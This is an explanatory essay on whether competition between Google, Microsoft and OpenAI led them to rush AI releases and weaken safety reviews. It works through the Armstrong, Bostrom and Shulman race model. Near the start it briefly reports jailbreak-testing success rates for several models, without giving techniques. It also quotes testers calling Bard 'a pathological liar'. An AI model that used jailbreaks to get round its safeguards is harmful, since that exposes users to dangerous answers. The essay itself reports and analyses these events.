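The companies' reports on MAI-Thinking-1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't compare the two models on safety. Microsoft tested its model with about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to give harmful answers. The most elaborate kind, in which the attacker adapts over several attempts, worked 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 26.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5.4. Microsoft's testers also spent months trying to make the model break its rules in conversation, but they didn't test what it would do with access to tools, which a programming model uses for most of its work.

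Google compared Gemini 3.1 Pro only with its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and found almost no change in how often the new model broke the company's content rules. Google also checked for more severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The model had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set below the point where Google thinks a model would seriously help attackers.

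These results can't be compared directly, as the programming scores can, because each company wrote its own tests and chose its own baselines. Microsoft also ran some public safety tests. On one, AIR-Bench, MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88, but Google's model card gives no AIR-Bench score for Gemini.

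## Whether the rivalry made Google move faster, and what that says about AI races

Google was already hurrying when Nadella said he wanted to make Google dance. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a council of senior Google executives met to review the company's AI plans, according to internal slides described in a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of many groups because of ChatGPT.

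*Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Pichai later denied declaring a "code red" but said he had been "asking teams to move with urgency". He disputed the label more than what happened.

By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Pichai then promised investors that Google would release its latest AI to the public "very soon", Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. The following week, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*, a post dated 6 February, the day before Nadella spoke.

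A sample answer in the launch material wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which a telescope on Earth had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error, according to Kahn. Microsoft presented the new Bing that same week, so investors may also have been reacting to that.

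In April 2023 Pichai merged Google's two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. According to PPC Land (2026), he told The Verge in May 2026 that Google had the technology when ChatGPT appeared but wasn't organised to move fast enough. He compared the merger to putting Stanford and MIT together. He also began running weekly reviews of the AI products Google was about to ship.

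Google had another public failure in February 2024, when users asked Gemini's image generator for historical scenes and got Asian Nazis and Black American founding fathers. "We got it wrong," Pichai told Bloomberg. Google stopped the tool from making pictures of people, and Pichai ordered a complete rebuild. The fault apparently came from an attempt to prevent bias that Google hadn't tested well enough. Haste may explain the inadequate testing, though Pichai blamed good intentions that had gone wrong.

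On 18 December 2024, two weeks after offering to compare models with Microsoft, Pichai told staff that Google had to "move faster as a company". *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'* (Ma, 2024) quotes the remark from audio that CNBC obtained. Pichai said Google had work to do on the Gemini app "to close the gap", presumably with ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT, Bing or the boast

There is strong evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry. The memo and recording cited ChatGPT directly, and Google changed its plans within weeks of the chatbot's release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that employees at Meta, which owns Facebook, also felt pressure to speed up, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Meta had no search engine to defend against Bing, so a threat from Microsoft can't easily explain the pressure there.

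Microsoft's product probably mattered too, but its effect is harder to isolate. The press had reported by January that Microsoft was preparing a chatbot version of Bing, so Google could have timed the Bard announcement to come before Microsoft's launch. None of the documents that reporters described shows that it did. After the launch, Mollman (2023) wrote that the speed of Microsoft's release had caught Google off guard. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices, which would have meant Google losing business directly to Microsoft.

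Nadella's words can't have caused the code red, the January plans or the Bard announcement, because he hadn't yet said them. They could have influenced what came later, but the memos, slides and recordings show no sign of it, and Pichai called such remarks noise. Microsoft's role as OpenAI's main backer is a more likely reason that Google moved faster.

Pichai's claim that Google began work on its new AI search in 2022 is consistent with this sequence, but it doesn't show whether the rivalry made Google move faster. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported that Google was already using language models to improve search results. But improving a list of links is different from writing the answer, and Kahn reported that Google built Bard quickly after ChatGPT came out.

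Three years later, in December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own as Gemini gained ground. He told staff that OpenAI would release a model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). In both emergencies, Google and OpenAI were reacting mainly to each other.

### What the companies did with their safeguards

The best evidence that Google relaxed its caution comes from its own slides, which predate Nadella's remark. They described a "Green Lane", a fast track that pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products sooner. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing them. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the planned search demonstration, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous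 or false content rather than prevent it. In a statement that also predates the remark, a spokesperson, Lily Lin, said that Google was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article from April 2023 that appeared in Insurance Journal, gave a harsher account based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. Screenshots showed that one employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

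The most serious allegation comes from unnamed people. They said that in March Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team found that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She did not deny in her reply that the reviewers had advised against the launch.

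Bloomberg also quoted Gennai telling colleagues in December 2022 that a product might need a score of only "80, 85 percent" on fairness to launch. Bloomberg didn't explain how its reporters obtained her words. Google kept a 100% threshold for child safety. Only current and former workers claimed that managers told safety staff not to get in the way of new AI tools. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

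Some of the people who trained Bard also complained about the pace. One contractor said raters had as little as five minutes to judge detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. Several contractors filed a complaint with the US labour board, saying they had lost their jobs for speaking out about pay and deadlines. Google said this was a matter for the contractors' employer, and that the ratings were one of many sources it used to train and test Bard.

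Microsoft had begun to hurry even earlier. In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, it cut a team that applied its ethical principles to product design to about seven people, from about 30 at its largest. John Montgomery, a vice-president, then told the team at a meeting that the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes him from a recording. Scott had warned in a 2019 email that Google was years ahead, so fear of Google had been driving Microsoft long before it put pressure on Google.

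Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, a month after the Bing launch. The company said it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had increased its overall investment in the work. The team had also warned that Bing's image generator could copy living artists' styles. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting either of the team's proposed remedies, one of which was to block living artists' names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

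### A model of a race

In theory, competitors can give up safety even when all of them would prefer not to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

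Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at complete safety and neither knows how skilled anyone is. Each then has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance rises to about 51%. Winning is worth 1, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The team also takes on an extra 1% risk of disaster if it wins. Since it wins about half the time, that risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005.

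Each team therefore gains by cutting safety. As both cut, winning becomes worth less, because a less safe project is less likely to succeed. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from a further cut falls to 0.005, the same as the loss, and the teams stop. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

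If both teams know each other's skill and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead in skill. If its skill is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5, its safety level falls to 0.1, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. When µ = 1, the average gap in skill between two teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds.

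The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum skill (µ) and enmity (*e*) | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows only its own | Both skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher µ lowers the risk because skill matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less. Less enmity also lowers it. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. Once teams know their own skill, making every team's skill public can raise or lower the risk. In the table, it raises the risk when µ = 2 and lowers it when enmity is only 0.5.

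The contest between Google and Microsoft differed from this model. Being first with a search chatbot didn't end the race, and Google could withdraw a faulty product and repair it. A bad answer also did more harm to the company responsible than to its competitors, as when Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error in February 2023. The model leaves out this reason for caution. It fits the fear of losing control of a very powerful AI better than the fear of a chatbot giving the wrong dose of Tylenol.

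### Whether boasts count as information

Unlike the knowledge in the paper's model, a boast is neither exact nor true. The paper doesn't discuss public remarks, so what follows is an inference. Nadella's comment gave Google almost no information about Microsoft's abilities beyond what the new Bing had shown the same day. Google learned much more from ChatGPT, which showed that a chatbot with known faults could reach 100 million users in two months.

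Pichai's offer to compare Google's models with Microsoft's would have produced something closer to the public information in the race model. In that model, such information is most dangerous when the gap between competitors is small. Google's models were far ahead of Microsoft's own in 2024, so the result would have given neither company much reason to cut corners. A close result against OpenAI would have been riskier, and developers already publish comparisons with rival models in almost every release.

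Boasts may do more to increase enmity. After a chief executive publicly promises to make a competitor dance, losing becomes more embarrassing for both sides, and in the model each team then gives up more safety to avoid losing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly warned in a 2018 paper that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

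Nadella called the competition with Google a "race" when he announced the new Bing, according to Fortune (2023). Pichai objected to the term in a Financial Times article that May, writing that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", as PYMNTS reported. By then Google had sped up its reviews and released Bard, so it was in the race even though he rejected the term. The rhetoric alone doesn't seem to explain any decision at either company.

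### The case for competition

Competition also gave people products that Google had been slow to offer. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure. By May 2023, Google had announced AI tools for writing emails, editing photos and previewing routes on a map.

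Google had held back LaMDA, and it offered AI-written search results as an experiment before showing them widely. But a trial helps only if the company fixes the problems it finds. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) noted that Google's AI search answers had been unreliable throughout months of public testing. It also criticised Microsoft over Recall, a Windows feature that took frequent screenshots of people's work, and argued that responsible companies test for longer and pace their releases.

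Nadella has offered a reason to think the race is less dangerous than the model suggests. In *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he didn't expect a single winner in AI. Companies that buy technology want several suppliers, he argued, and free, openly available models limit any one developer's power. He recalled that when Microsoft was starting Azure, investors told him Amazon had already won cloud computing. He also expected governments to step in if AI became as powerful as people predicted.

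If Nadella is right, companies lose less by coming second, so developers have less reason to take risks to be first. But he made an exception for some consumer markets, citing ChatGPT as an early lead that had lasted. Search and chatbots are consumer markets too, so the exception covers the contest he started with Google. Even if several companies can share a market profitably, they could all still release products too early.

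### Holding back alone

In his May 2026 interview, Pichai partly blamed competition for "AI slop", the mass of poor AI-generated material online, because companies in a young market have a reason to release things before anyone has set standards.

In 2023 Pichai told the New York Times that "you can't unilaterally get safety in A.I.," whether as a company or a country. He said that AI, like climate change, affects everyone, so people would come together over time to deal with it. Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, found the comparison far too hopeful because the world is plainly not solving climate change.

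The model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that one company might achieve little by slowing down alone. In the first two-team example, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.5. If one team then returns to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's score drops and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. Because the less careful team wins the rest of the time, the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both teams returned to complete safety, it would fall to zero.
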